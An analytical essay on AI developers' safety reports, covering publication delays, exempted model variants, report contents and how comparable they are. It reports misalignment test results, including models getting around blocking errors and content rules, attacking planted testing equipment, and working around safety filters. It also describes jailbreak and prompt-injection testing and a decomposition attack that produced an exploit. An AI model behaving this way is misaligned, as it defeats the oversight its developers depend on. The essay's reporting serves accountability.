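The same caution applies to Google's newest models, because Google DeepMind's index may not be up to date. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Carbon's general release on 10 November. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) followed on 12 November and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) on 18 November, but the newest entry in the index is dated 5 November. Carbon is the most important of the three to check because *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) describes it as Google's strongest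 model, with state-of-the-art ability in cybersecurity. Test results for a weaker member of the family would be little guide to its limits.

All the measured delays of three weeks or more were for models released between February and July 2025. The earliest was OpenAI's deep research, which browses the web and writes long reports. Google had improved by November 2025, when it published a card for Gemini 3 Pro on release day. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), a separate document on severe risks, came out the same month. California's governor had already signed the law setting a deadline, but the deadline wasn't yet in force, so it can't be the whole explanation for the change.

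Gemini 4 Argon had a fuller set of documents. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September as "rolling out soon", but ordinary subscribers had to wait a fortnight (Oberoi, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon is finally here, and it's not just for coders*). The release date is therefore 13 October, when Google opened the model to developers and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). The model card carries that date, as does a blog post on the model's safety, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which went up two hours after the launch post. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October, runs to more than 90 pages, whereas eighteen months earlier Google took three weeks to produce six pages.

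Anthropic's record is evidence that a developer can finish a thorough report within a launch schedule. Its card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 ran to about 120 pages and came out on release day in May 2025. Anthropic said in the card that its decisions about how to deploy the two models were "informed by the testing described here". If that is accurate, the company had the results before launch, and most of the remaining work was writing them up.

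### Grok 4

Grok 4 had the longest measured delay in the table. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released the model in July 2025 without a safety report and gave no reason. Its representatives didn't answer questions about whether a report existed or would appear, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. The Future of Life Institute also found no model card for xAI's earlier model, Grok 3, and no safety evaluations in the post that announced it.

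Dan Hendrycks, a director of the Center for AI Safety who advises xAI, denied that the company had done no safety testing. He said it had run dangerous capability evaluations on Grok 4 but gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". He wondered which tests xAI had run, whether it had run them properly, and whether more safeguards were needed given the results. Marks works for a competitor, but his questions were good, and Hendrycks's assurance didn't answer any of them.

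Meanwhile, users found behaviour that no document had described. When asked for its opinion on political subjects, including Israel and Palestine, Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering. When asked for its surname, it searched the internet and answered "MechaHitler", from a viral meme about an earlier version of Grok. xAI changed the model's instructions and published the changes. A routine test of political questions could have revealed the searches for Musk's views, but a safety report probably wouldn't have caught the surname problem, since the meme was only days old.

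xAI dated its card for Grok 4 20 August, 42 days after the launch. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) followed on 19 September, the day that model came out. It reused a test from the Grok 4 card of whether the model refuses to help with serious crimes, such as making explosives or hacking into computers. So within about ten weeks xAI had gone from publishing nothing at launch to publishing on the day. These early cards were short, and Campsie and colleagues counted Grok 4.6 as the first in the series to have an extensive one.

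### "Not a frontier model"

Other companies did explain why they published no new report. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 and said it would not publish a technical safety report because the model was "not a frontier model". Two days later, it released o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks, and published a report on them at the same time.

For dangerous capabilities, this argument has some force. If a stronger model can't give much help with a bioweapon, a weaker one from the same company probably can't either. But this assumes the stronger model is also stronger at the dangerous task, which a lead on many benchmarks doesn't guarantee. OpenAI was also advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found certain risks, all below the level at which it would hold a model back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that it was unknown whether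 GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. Without a report, outsiders had no good way to find out.

The argument doesn't work for behaviour, because how often a model refuses harmful requests, is jailbroken or misleads users depends on how the developer trained it, and a less capable model can easily do worse. OpenAI can publish these results with little effort on its Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page with running scores on harmful content, jailbreaks and false statements. The page covered nine models when the Future of Life Institute reviewed it in 2025. A model without a system card can still have scores there, but the page doesn't cover dangerous capabilities.

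Another problem is that the company itself decides which models need a safety report. OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with its own best models, and by that standard a company with one very strong model can exempt every weaker model it sells. The White House commitments, read narrowly, arguably allow this. Customers who choose GPT-4.1 because it is cheap and fast still have to decide whether to trust it.

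### Experimental and preview models

Google's index has cards for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. The reason given in a footnote is that Google released Gemini 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Google made a similar distinction with Gemini 2.5 Pro by delaying the full report until after the preview.

The best arguments for delaying a report on an experimental model would justify publishing a short, provisional card, but not publishing nothing. The model changes quickly, so a report may be out of date within weeks, and the developer might learn things from a preview that belong in the report. Google states in its cards that it may update them as a model improves, and it changed the Gemini 2.5 Pro card several times. OpenAI published a card on the first day of the GPT-5.6 preview, when only selected partners had the model.

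The label "experimental" would matter more if it limited who could use the model. A test with fifty people who have signed an agreement carries less risk than a public launch, and it gives the public less reason to expect a report. An experimental model on a public website is as easy to misuse as a finished one, and may be riskier if the developer is still working on its safeguards.

### One full report per model family

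Google told Kahn and Nolan in 2025 that it would publish a more complete safety report "once per model family". Bankston worried that this would leave out versions fine-tuned for purposes such as coding or cybersecurity, since the extra training can make them behave very differently from the original model.

Gemini 3.5 Flash shipped on 19 May, according to the newsletter post *Model Drop* (2026), and its model card was online the same day. In July 2026, someone remarked that Gemini 3.5 had no safety report comparable to those of its rivals. Flash was the main model this could have meant, because Google hadn't released a Gemini 3.5 Pro at the time. CometAPI, which sells access to many developers' models, found that Google still listed Pro as "coming soon" even after Gemini 3.7 Flash had appeared.

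The remark is wrong if it means that Google published nothing, but fairer if it means that what Google published had little substance. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* (2026) refers readers to the Gemini 3 Flash card for the training data, hardware, known limitations, safety policies and content safety testing methods, and to Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) for risks and mitigations. The new safety figures come from automated tests and give only the change from Gemini 3 Flash, such as 3.9 percentage points on text, not the rate itself.

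The section on severe risks also relies mostly on tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google found that this model reached none of its Critical Capability Levels, Google's version of capability thresholds. It judged that Gemini 3.5 Flash was not materially more capable in the relevant areas and was therefore unlikely to reach any either. Earlier models in the series had set off an early warning for hacking, so Google ran extra hacking tests. It reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed below the threshold but gives no scores.

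Is Gemini 3.1 Pro a good stand-in? The benchmark results in the same card are mixed:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding through a command line | 76.2% | 70.3% |
| MCP Atlas | Multi-step work with software tools | 83.6% | 78.2% |
| Finance Agent v2 | Financial analysis | 57.9% | 43.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Hard academic questions | 40.2% | 44.4% |
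| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 72.1% | 77.1% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at academic questions, so it seems a reasonable stand-in for tests of biological and chemical knowledge. Gemini 3.5 Flash is better at carrying out long tasks with software tools. That skill matters most for hacking and automating AI research, both risk areas in Google's framework. Google ran new tests for hacking, but the card reports no separate test for AI research, even though Gemini 3.5 Flash is the better coder. Google may well be right that the difference was too small to matter, but the card doesn't include the numbers readers would need to check this.

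Later cards made the chain of references longer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the 3.6 card for the rules on acceptable use. *Gemini 3.6 Flash* refers them to the 3.5 card, which refers them to the Gemini 3 Flash card. Someone who wants to know what Google allowed people to do with its August 2026 model has to open four documents, the last from December 2025.

Sharing a report across a model family makes sense for things that stay the same, such as the hardware. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card*, published with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, similarly describes the safety approach as largely the same as in the cards for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. For the parts that change, a developer could report the old model's score next to the new one's, as Google already does for coding.

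### The same model with more computing time

OpenAI has usually not published separate system cards for the "Pro" versions of its main models. These versions are slower and much more expensive than the ordinary models, but appear to use the same weights. A Pro version runs the model several times on the same question and then combines the results or picks the best, a technique known as parallel test-time compute.

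The practice goes back at least to June 2025, when OpenAI said that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card for full safety details. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, objected that safety depends on more than the model itself, which is why these documents are called system cards rather than model cards. He argued that if OpenAI had skipped a full assessment under its Preparedness Framework because it expected similar results and had other launches to prepare, it should say so. He added that lax processes become more dangerous as the models improve. Zvi Mowshowitz wanted o3-pro's test results, which were presumably different from o3's, added to the charts in the o3 card.

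In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI explained more fully why it didn't repeat most of the safety tests on GPT-5 Thinking Pro. OpenAI said the Pro version was GPT-5 Thinking with a setting for parallel computing time, so the ordinary model's safety results were "strong proxies" for the Pro version's. But it acknowledged that extra computing time can raise scores on some tests, and because GPT-5 Thinking was already near the High threshold for biology, it ran the biological evaluations on the Pro version too.

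GPT-5.2 Pro came out on 11 December 2025. The card published that day names GPT-5.2 Instant and GPT-5.2 Thinking but not Pro. Similarly, on 5 March 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro with a card for Thinking only.

Two safety researchers then complained publicly that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the world's best model for several dangerous kinds of work (biological research, hacking operations and computer use) and that OpenAI had released it without publishing any safety tests. OpenAI had clearly run some tests on Pro, because it published scores on some capability benchmarks at launch. The researchers said they would bet significant money that OpenAI's internal safety tests of Pro were less thorough than the ones in the Thinking card.

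The researchers had noticed the gap by accident. While preparing a safety evaluation of another company's model, they mistakenly ran LAB-Bench, a set of questions on practical biology research, on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Pro scored a surprisingly high 78.3% on questions about scientific figures without tools, comparable to the score with tools of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic didn't release until February 2026. The researchers estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro had been the best available model for biology work that could be misused for about two months, while no safety results for it had been published.

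They thought GPT-5.4 Pro was highly unlikely to cause a catastrophe, largely because OpenAI's filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests also protect the Pro version. They worried that people who track the risks of AI had been relying on developers to publish results for their best models, and could no longer do so.

After readers responded, the researchers corrected their post to say that the practice was older than they had thought and that other people had criticised it in the cases of o3-pro and GPT-5. They also accepted that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra components around it, so "system" was a better word for it than "model". They kept their recommendations, the main one being that an existing organisation should set up a team of one to three people to test such systems soon after release.

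The correction weakens the charge that OpenAI released an untested model. The narrower question of whether results for the ordinary model are strong proxies remains open.

One commenter suggested that OpenAI might think Pro adds no new danger if the ordinary model was properly cleared for release. Customers can already build something like Pro by sending a model the same question many times and having a model choose the best answer, so before releasing the ordinary model, a developer has to be confident that it is safe even when a malicious customer does this. Customers can't copy Pro exactly, because OpenAI doesn't show them the model's full reasoning, but they can get fairly close.

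This is a good argument if OpenAI's tests of the ordinary model include that kind of repeated effort. If they measure single attempts, a system that makes repeated attempts could score much higher than the ordinary model. For example, if a model solves a dangerous problem in 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of eight succeeds is 1 − 0.8<sup>8</sup>, or about 83%. A system that always recognised the right answer would score 83%, and one that picked at random would score 20%. Real systems fall somewhere between. The gain should be largest where a computer can check the answer, as with a working exploit for a security flaw. It should be smaller for advice on laboratory work, where a wrong answer can look as convincing as a right one.

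How much the gap matters also depends on how close the ordinary model is to a threshold. If it is far below, a moderate gain changes nothing. If OpenAI already applies the safeguards for the High threshold, a higher score on the Pro version won't lead to stronger ones unless that score approaches the Critical threshold. The gap is dangerous when the ordinary model is just under a threshold, and OpenAI recognised this when it ran the extra biological tests on GPT-5. The cards for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 don't report similar tests of Pro, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI ran them and left them out or decided they weren't needed.

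Brundage's point holds even if the proxies are good. People pay for the Pro version because it performs better than the ordinary one, and OpenAI published benchmark scores for GPT-5.4 Pro to show this. It is hard to argue that the difference is too small to mention in the safety report when OpenAI advertises it. By contrast, Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which also spends extra computing time on hard questions, got its own document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August 2025.

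OpenAI could resolve most of this by running its dangerous capability evaluations on both versions and publishing both sets of scores. Pro is expensive to run, so OpenAI might reasonably limit this to the areas where the ordinary model is close to a threshold. But two outsiders ran a biology benchmark for $6,000 by mistake, so cost is a weak excuse for a company of OpenAI's size.

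## What does a safety report usually contain?

A full safety report from a leading developer usually covers nine subjects: training data, harmful requests, resistance to attack, user wellbeing, hallucination, dangerous capabilities, alignment, safeguards, and the decision under the safety framework. Developers arrange these differently, and some leave several out. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra, both from the same week of September 2026, are good examples.

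### Training data

The description of the training data is usually the shortest part of a safety report, and it has almost no numbers. Anthropic's is less than a page long. Anthropic trained its model on public web pages, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models, and the model's knowledge ends in June 2026. Anthropic doesn't list the datasets or give their size. OpenAI's description of Astra's training data is even vaguer.

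Anyone interested in a model's training data has to look beyond the system card, to a separate summary that EU law requires developers to publish. AIAL's *GPT-5.6 Luna* (2026) scores one of these summaries for transparency and usefulness, and reports that OpenAI last updated the summary two weeks after the model came out.

### Harmful requests and attacks

The basic refusal test gives the model harmful requests and measures the share of answers that don't help with the harm. Anthropic's prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of them through the API with no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to each conversation). With the system prompt from Anthropic's chat site, the figure was 99.53%. The failure rate fell from about 5.3% to 0.5%, so the model behaves noticeably differently for a business that uses the API without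 safety instructions than for consumers on the chat site.

The API score was also below Claude Opus 5's 96.34%, mostly because of questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model refused to name an injection dose, then explained how to make injecting safer. Anthropic deliberately grades strictly and flagged many answers of this kind, including some that a drugs charity might have considered acceptable.

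OpenAI measures something similar, the share of responses that comply with its policies, but it tests models on conversations that earlier models handled badly. A model with a low score in OpenAI's table therefore isn't necessarily less safe than one with a high score in Anthropic's. Both companies also check how often a model refuses harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

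For jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the share of attacks that the model resists. Half the attacks in its fixed set come from an attacker model that OpenAI didn't use in training, which helps show whether the model can resist attacks beyond those it was trained on. In a harder test, the attacker adapts over several turns and gets multiple attempts, and the model passes only if it resists every one.

The number of attempts matters just as much for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In OpenAI's tests, the share of individual attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. Gray Swan, a security company, used different attacks and estimated that the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts fell from 27.0% to 8.5%. Some of the gap between the 0.21% of attacks that succeeded against Astra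 in OpenAI's tests and Gray Swan's 8.5% comes from counting 15 attempts instead of one. If attempts were independent, a 0.21% chance of success on each would mean about a 3% chance of at least one success in 15.

### Wellbeing and hallucination

OpenAI tests its models in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional dependence or self-harm, and reports the share of the model's messages that comply with policy. One terrible message in a long conversation barely lowers that score, even though it could be the message that matters most to a suicidal user. OpenAI also scores the model's behaviour with users under 18 in six categories, including eating disorders and sexual content. Anthropic has separate tests for suicide and self-harm, disordered eating and child safety.

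HealthBench, a public test of health advice, scores answers out of 100 against a list of criteria. Long answers tend to meet more criteria, so OpenAI adjusts for length. On the version for clinicians, it subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. OpenAI reruns conversations in which users flagged an error, then counts how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. Anthropic asks the model factual questions without giving it references and counts right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Mythos 5.1 abstained less often than Mythos 5. It gave more right answers but also more wrong ones, and its net score was slightly lower. Whether Mythos 5.1 is worse for a user depends on how much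 they mind a wrong answer compared with no answer.

### Dangerous capabilities and alignment

Dangerous capability results are reported in the widest variety of units: percentages, counts of working attacks, expert ratings, and comparisons with human specialists. The choice of unit can affect whether a new model appears more capable than earlier ones. In one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the model looks for flaws in open-source software and tries to exploit them. Mythos 5.1 found a flaw in 78.7% of trials, slightly less often than Mythos 5 or Opus 5. But it reached the top grade, taking control of what the program does next, on 17 targets, compared with 13 for Mythos 5 and 4 for Opus 5.

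Tests also become less useful as models improve. Anthropic no longer runs its automated tests of AI research ability because recent models have beaten the best human scores on many of them. It now relies on how fast its own research is going and on its staff's experience of working with the model. In one remaining test, a model must diagnose real problems that Anthropic's engineers have solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its researchers would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower.

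Alignment tests look for behaviour the developer didn't intend, such as ignoring a restriction or lying about finished work. Developers usually report the share of test runs in which the model misbehaves. OpenAI gave its models office tasks in which an error message or a content rule blocked the way. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In another test, OpenAI set very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the nearby testing equipment. Sol mounted substantial attacks on the equipment 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. After publication, OpenAI added a warning that this result doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

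Anthropic monitors its staff's use of new models. It found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This rate can't be compared directly with OpenAI's result for Astra, because OpenAI built situations to provoke misbehaviour, while Anthropic counted it in ordinary work, where a model may seldom have a reason to misbehave.

### Safeguards and the framework decision

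Filters are measured mainly by the share of harmful requests they catch and the share of harmless ones they block by mistake. Fable 5.1's hacking filter has two stages. A detector that uses little compute checks the model's internal activity on all traffic, and a second model examines whatever the detector flags. On most products, Claude Opus 4.8 answers the blocked requests instead. Anthropic argues that Fable 5.1 is therefore no more useful to a hacker than Opus 4.8, and publishes no hacking scores for Fable 5.1.

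Developers also report how long testers tried to get past a model's safeguards and what they achieved. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours on Fable 5.1 and found no universal jailbreak. But in ten sessions its testers split an attack into innocent-looking requests, and in four of those they got a working exploit after a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic's policy allows each of the separate requests, and the company expects that weaker models could do about as well without Fable 5.1. It reports no test of that expectation.

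Developers use judgment, rather than a single score, to decide which tier of their safety framework a model belongs in. Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, but Anthropic placed it in the lower of two tiers for hacking. The higher tier requires a model to run whole operations by itself and develop new kinds of attack, and Anthropic hadn't seen it do the latter.

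### From a biology test to a decision

The biology chapter of the same card takes up about 17 pages and shows how much judgement it takes to get from a test score to a decision. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known kind of weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new one.

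Three automated tests are relevant to CB-1. In two long tasks on obtaining a virus, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test it scored 0.58, compared with an expert average of 0.221. In the third test, the model has to design DNA fragments that would get past suppliers' screening and still assemble into a virus. It met all five criteria for one pathogen out of ten, and even low concern would require meeting them for all ten. Anthropic doubts that this test predicts whether the designs would work, and plans to drop it.

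Anthropic concludes from these results that the model "may" cross CB-1 and treats it as if it does, but the executive summary states without qualification that the model has CB-1 capabilities. The difference has little practical effect because the same safeguards apply either way.

Whether the model has reached CB-2 is harder to decide. In one test, the model studied data on RNA sequences and designed better ones. It scored above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled human participants, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human at prediction. In the other test, it predicted which altered virus shells would assemble correctly, and did better than a specialised protein model. It cleared Anthropic's first benchmark in both tests. Anthropic bases the decision mainly on exercises with people, because it calls these automated tests necessary but not sufficient. On the automated scores alone,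 the model would look close to CB-2 or past it.

In the main exercise, experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with the model's help and rated that help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and simple searches) to 4 (insights that few experts in the world could offer). The median rating in biology was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, a third gave it 0, and nobody gave it 4. Biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. The experts complained that the model guessed doses, made scaling errors and offered few new ideas.

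| Step | What Anthropic reports | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for CB-1 | Above the benchmark on two of three kinds of test | Numbers |
| CB-1 decision | May cross; treated as crossed | Staff judgement, supported by the scores |
| Automated tests for CB-2 | Above the first benchmark on both | Numbers |
| Expert exercise | Median of 2 out of 4 in biology | Experts' opinions, given as numbers |
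| CB-2 decision | Not crossed | Staff judgement of the model's weaknesses |
| Safeguards | CB-1 protections, plus limits on risky research biology | Staff judgement |
| Remaining CB-1 risk | Low but "not negligible" | Staff judgement |

Anthropic bases its CB-2 decision on four weaknesses in the model: few original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misread scientific literature, and badly calibrated technical advice. The expert ratings support this assessment, but another exercise gives evidence against it. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, planned a defence against an engineered crop disease. Two teams had plant specialists and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but the best generalist team beat one of them on every measure, and graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven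 of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. The sample was very small, and a PhD in plant disease is far short of world-leading expertise in weapons. Still, this is the chapter's closest test of whether a model can replace a specialist.

The experts mostly used an earlier helpful-only version, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses are more pronounced in this version than in the final model. That would bias the exercise towards the conclusion Anthropic reached, and the company admits that it is modestly less confident as a result. According to an early passage in the card, all the framework evaluations used the final version, which contradicts the biology chapter's description of using the earlier one.

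The decision seems reasonable, but a reader couldn't prove it wrong, because Anthropic doesn't say what score for originality or strategic judgement would have changed it. A wrong decision would do less harm with Fable 5.1, because Anthropic restricted the model's help with risky biological research without waiting for CB-2. Those restrictions are as tight as Fable 5's and tighter than Opus 5's. The decision matters more for Mythos 5.1, which approved life scientists can use with some of the restrictions relaxed.

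### Five companies compared

The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is risk assessment. The institute's staff collected public documents and sent the companies a survey, which xAI didn't return. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−.

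These grades measure published evidence, so a company that tests carefully and publishes little will do badly. The institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume that company reports are truthful. The index's record of what each company published is more useful than the letters:

| Risk area | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4.7) | OpenAI (GPT-5.5) | Google DeepMind (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Meta (Muse Spark) | xAI (Grok 4.1) |
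|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | CB-1 uncertain, safeguards applied; below CB-2 | High, below Critical | Below early-warning level | High before safeguards, moderate or lower after | Scores, no rating |
| Hacking | Similar to previous model; no framework decision | High, below Critical | Early warning reached, threshold not reached | Moderate | Scores, no rating |
| AI research | Below threshold | Below High | Below early-warning level | Moderate or lower, as part of loss of control | Nothing found |
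| Misalignment | Risk "very low" | No evidence of high severity; no formal level | Below early-warning level | Moderate or lower, as part of loss of control | Scores for deception and flattery, no rating |
| Manipulation | Two tests of influence campaigns; no framework decision | Nothing found | Below early-warning level | Nothing found | Covered with misalignment |

The ratings within a row use different scales. Meta's "moderate" for biology describes the risk left after safeguards, while OpenAI's "High" describes what the model can do. Of the four companies with ratings, only Google found no cause for alarm in biology. Its model may have been weaker there, or its threshold may have been higher, and we can't tell which from the ratings alone. xAI published scores without connecting them to any threshold, so readers had to decide for themselves what the scores meant.

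The evidence stops at 3 June 2026, six days before the date on the Fable 5 card, and newer models have since replaced all five in the table. The biggest change is in hacking. OpenAI moved from High to Critical with GPT-6 Astra, two days after Anthropic had put Mythos 5.1, its strongest hacking model, in the lower of its two tiers. The definitions of OpenAI's Critical level and Anthropic's higher tier are fairly similar, since both require a model to attack without human guidance. The two cards don't show whether Astra was the better hacker or the companies set different thresholds. Both use ExploitGym, a public test of turning known flaws into attacks, but Anthropic reports the number of successful attacks across the test, while OpenAI used the hardest problems to see whether its models would cheat.

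In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of incidents during hacking evaluations, not a new test score. A helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range for the higher tier on manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed too easy for current models and the people being manipulated were simulated. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra reached OpenAI's High level for AI research.

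The index is probably most out of date on xAI and Google, since it predates xAI's extensive card for Grok 4.6 and Google's long report on Gemini 4 Argon. Many of its details about Google's methods had to come from a report on an older model, Gemini 3 Pro.

### Length and comparability

The contents list of Anthropic's September card runs to page 210. Alignment takes up 49 pages, general capabilities 40 and the framework evaluations 31. Model welfare, meaning how the model seems to regard its own situation, takes up 27 pages, almost twice as many as hacking. In *GPT-5.6*, Mowshowitz called OpenAI's card for that model a light read by his standards and found that it lacked a lot of what Anthropic includes.

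Campsie and colleagues report 476,000 words across 22 documents and an average of 30,700 words, but 22 documents of that length would total about 675,000 words. The figures fit only if the average covers just the longer system cards, of which there can be at most 15, and the rest are much shorter model cards. The Free Systems collection has since grown to 28 trading cards, but it has one per model, not one per document, so Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have separate trading cards even though they share a system card. The GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long by the collection's count. It was the longest OpenAI card in the set but still below the average, which shows how much Anthropic's cards raise the average.

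Longer reports haven't made the models easier to compare. Campsie and colleagues found that companies often run different tests, and that when they run the same one, they may use different versions, tools or amounts of reasoning. Many scores are also close to the maximum. The Virology Capabilities Test is one of the few that several companies and outside testers use, but even its scores are hard to compare. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58, and SecureBio measured 61% for an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, but SecureBio left out refused questions, while Anthropic took several of its scores from a helpful-only version to get around refusals.

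Comparisons within one company can be unreliable too. When Anthropic updated its version of the virology test, Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their ranking although neither model had changed. Anthropic considers differences of this size meaningless, and similar gaps between companies deserve no more weight. OpenAI warns that scores from its older cards generally aren't comparable with new ones because its policies, graders and test sets keep changing. The safest comparison is between models in the same table, where the company has at least tried to test them the same way.

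### Addenda and updates

Developers often add to an existing report when they release a related model or change how people use one. OpenAI covered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card on 22 September 2026, and a week later it added another appendix on dots, a line of always-on agents that run on Astra. For GPT-5.6, it instead published a separate update in August.

The August update followed a change to ChatGPT. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), paying subscribers got a revised GPT-5.6 Sol that handled both quick replies and long reasoning, and free users got GPT-5.6 Luna with no limit on text conversations. OpenAI had already covered Luna in its July card, as the cheapest of three models, but from August a huge number of people, many of them presumably teenagers, would use it every day.

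OpenAI measured safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most people use the models that way, and dangerous capabilities at the highest, to find the upper limit. It also published its first separate tests for users under 18. For the safeguards against severe risks, it referred readers to the July card. It is sensible for an update to report new results for what has changed and refer to an earlier report for the rest.

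An appendix can also change how people should read the original report. OpenAI had revised some of its alignment tests by the time it added GPT-6 Sol and Luna, so it ran Astra on the new versions and put those results in the appendix. The main text still gives Astra's old scores, with a note, so readers need the appendix to compare Astra with Sol.

Corrections can matter as well, even when they look minor. The day after publishing its card for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Anthropic removed a quotation that had come from a different model and corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the group's latest report. Anthropic's change log records both changes. When OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores, its log left out the old ones, so a reader can't tell from the log how large the error was or whether it had made the model look better or worse.

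## What is usually missing, or reported too thinly to check?

Leading developers usually publish a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. They are much less likely to publish the information needed to interpret it, such as how hard they tried to draw out the model's ability or how well human experts do on the same questions. Many documents from smaller developers, and many for products built on top of a model, contain no safety results.

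### What the systematic reviews found

Reed and colleagues have examined the reporting of individual tests most closely. In October 2025 they compared three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped write for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its checklist covers details such as how many questions a test has, who or what graded the answers, and which version of the model was tested. For most tests, two of the three researchers separately scored the report on each criterion. All three then settled the disagreements and sent the results to the companies for comment.

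For 16 of the 23 criteria in the summary, at least one report gave some or all of the information, but only eight criteria had a report that gave all of it. The reporting on any single test covered fewer criteria. OpenAI gave at least some of the information on 11 of 20 applicable criteria for a test of laboratory protocols, but on only 8 of 22 for a set of long questions about biological risk. Anthropic's best-documented test reached 11 of 23 and Google's 5 of 19. All three companies failed to meet the same seven criteria, which included providing a sample question, a full account of elicitation, and a statement of which results would have led to a different conclusion.

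Reed and colleagues picked these reports because they were unusually detailed, so an average report from that spring would probably have scored lower. The 2026 cards are longer and might score higher, but Anthropic's September 2026 card still doesn't state what result would have changed the company's CB-2 decision.

Release reports give less detail on subjects other than severe risks. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) scored 186 reports that developers published at release and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders, on how well they covered seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental cost, privacy, financial cost, and the labour of the people who label data and moderate content. A zero meant the subject wasn't mentioned, and a three meant there was enough detail to understand the result. Developers'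 release reports averaged 0.72, and outside evaluations averaged 2.62.

The comparison with outside studies probably exaggerates the gap, because the researchers found those studies by searching for each subject but gave developers a zero for every subject they left out. The developers' scores are still low, and some companies' scores have fallen. Meta scored the full three points on bias for Llama 1 and Llama 2, but one point for Llama 4 in 2025. Anthropic's cards are long, but it averaged 0.51 across the seven subjects and scored zero on environmental impact.

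*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) reviewed the documents for five leading models and 100 ordinary model cards from Hugging Face. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture, performance and computing needs. About 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often only in passing. The cards used 947 different section names, 97 of them for usage information alone, so it is hard to find the same fact in two cards even when both contain it.

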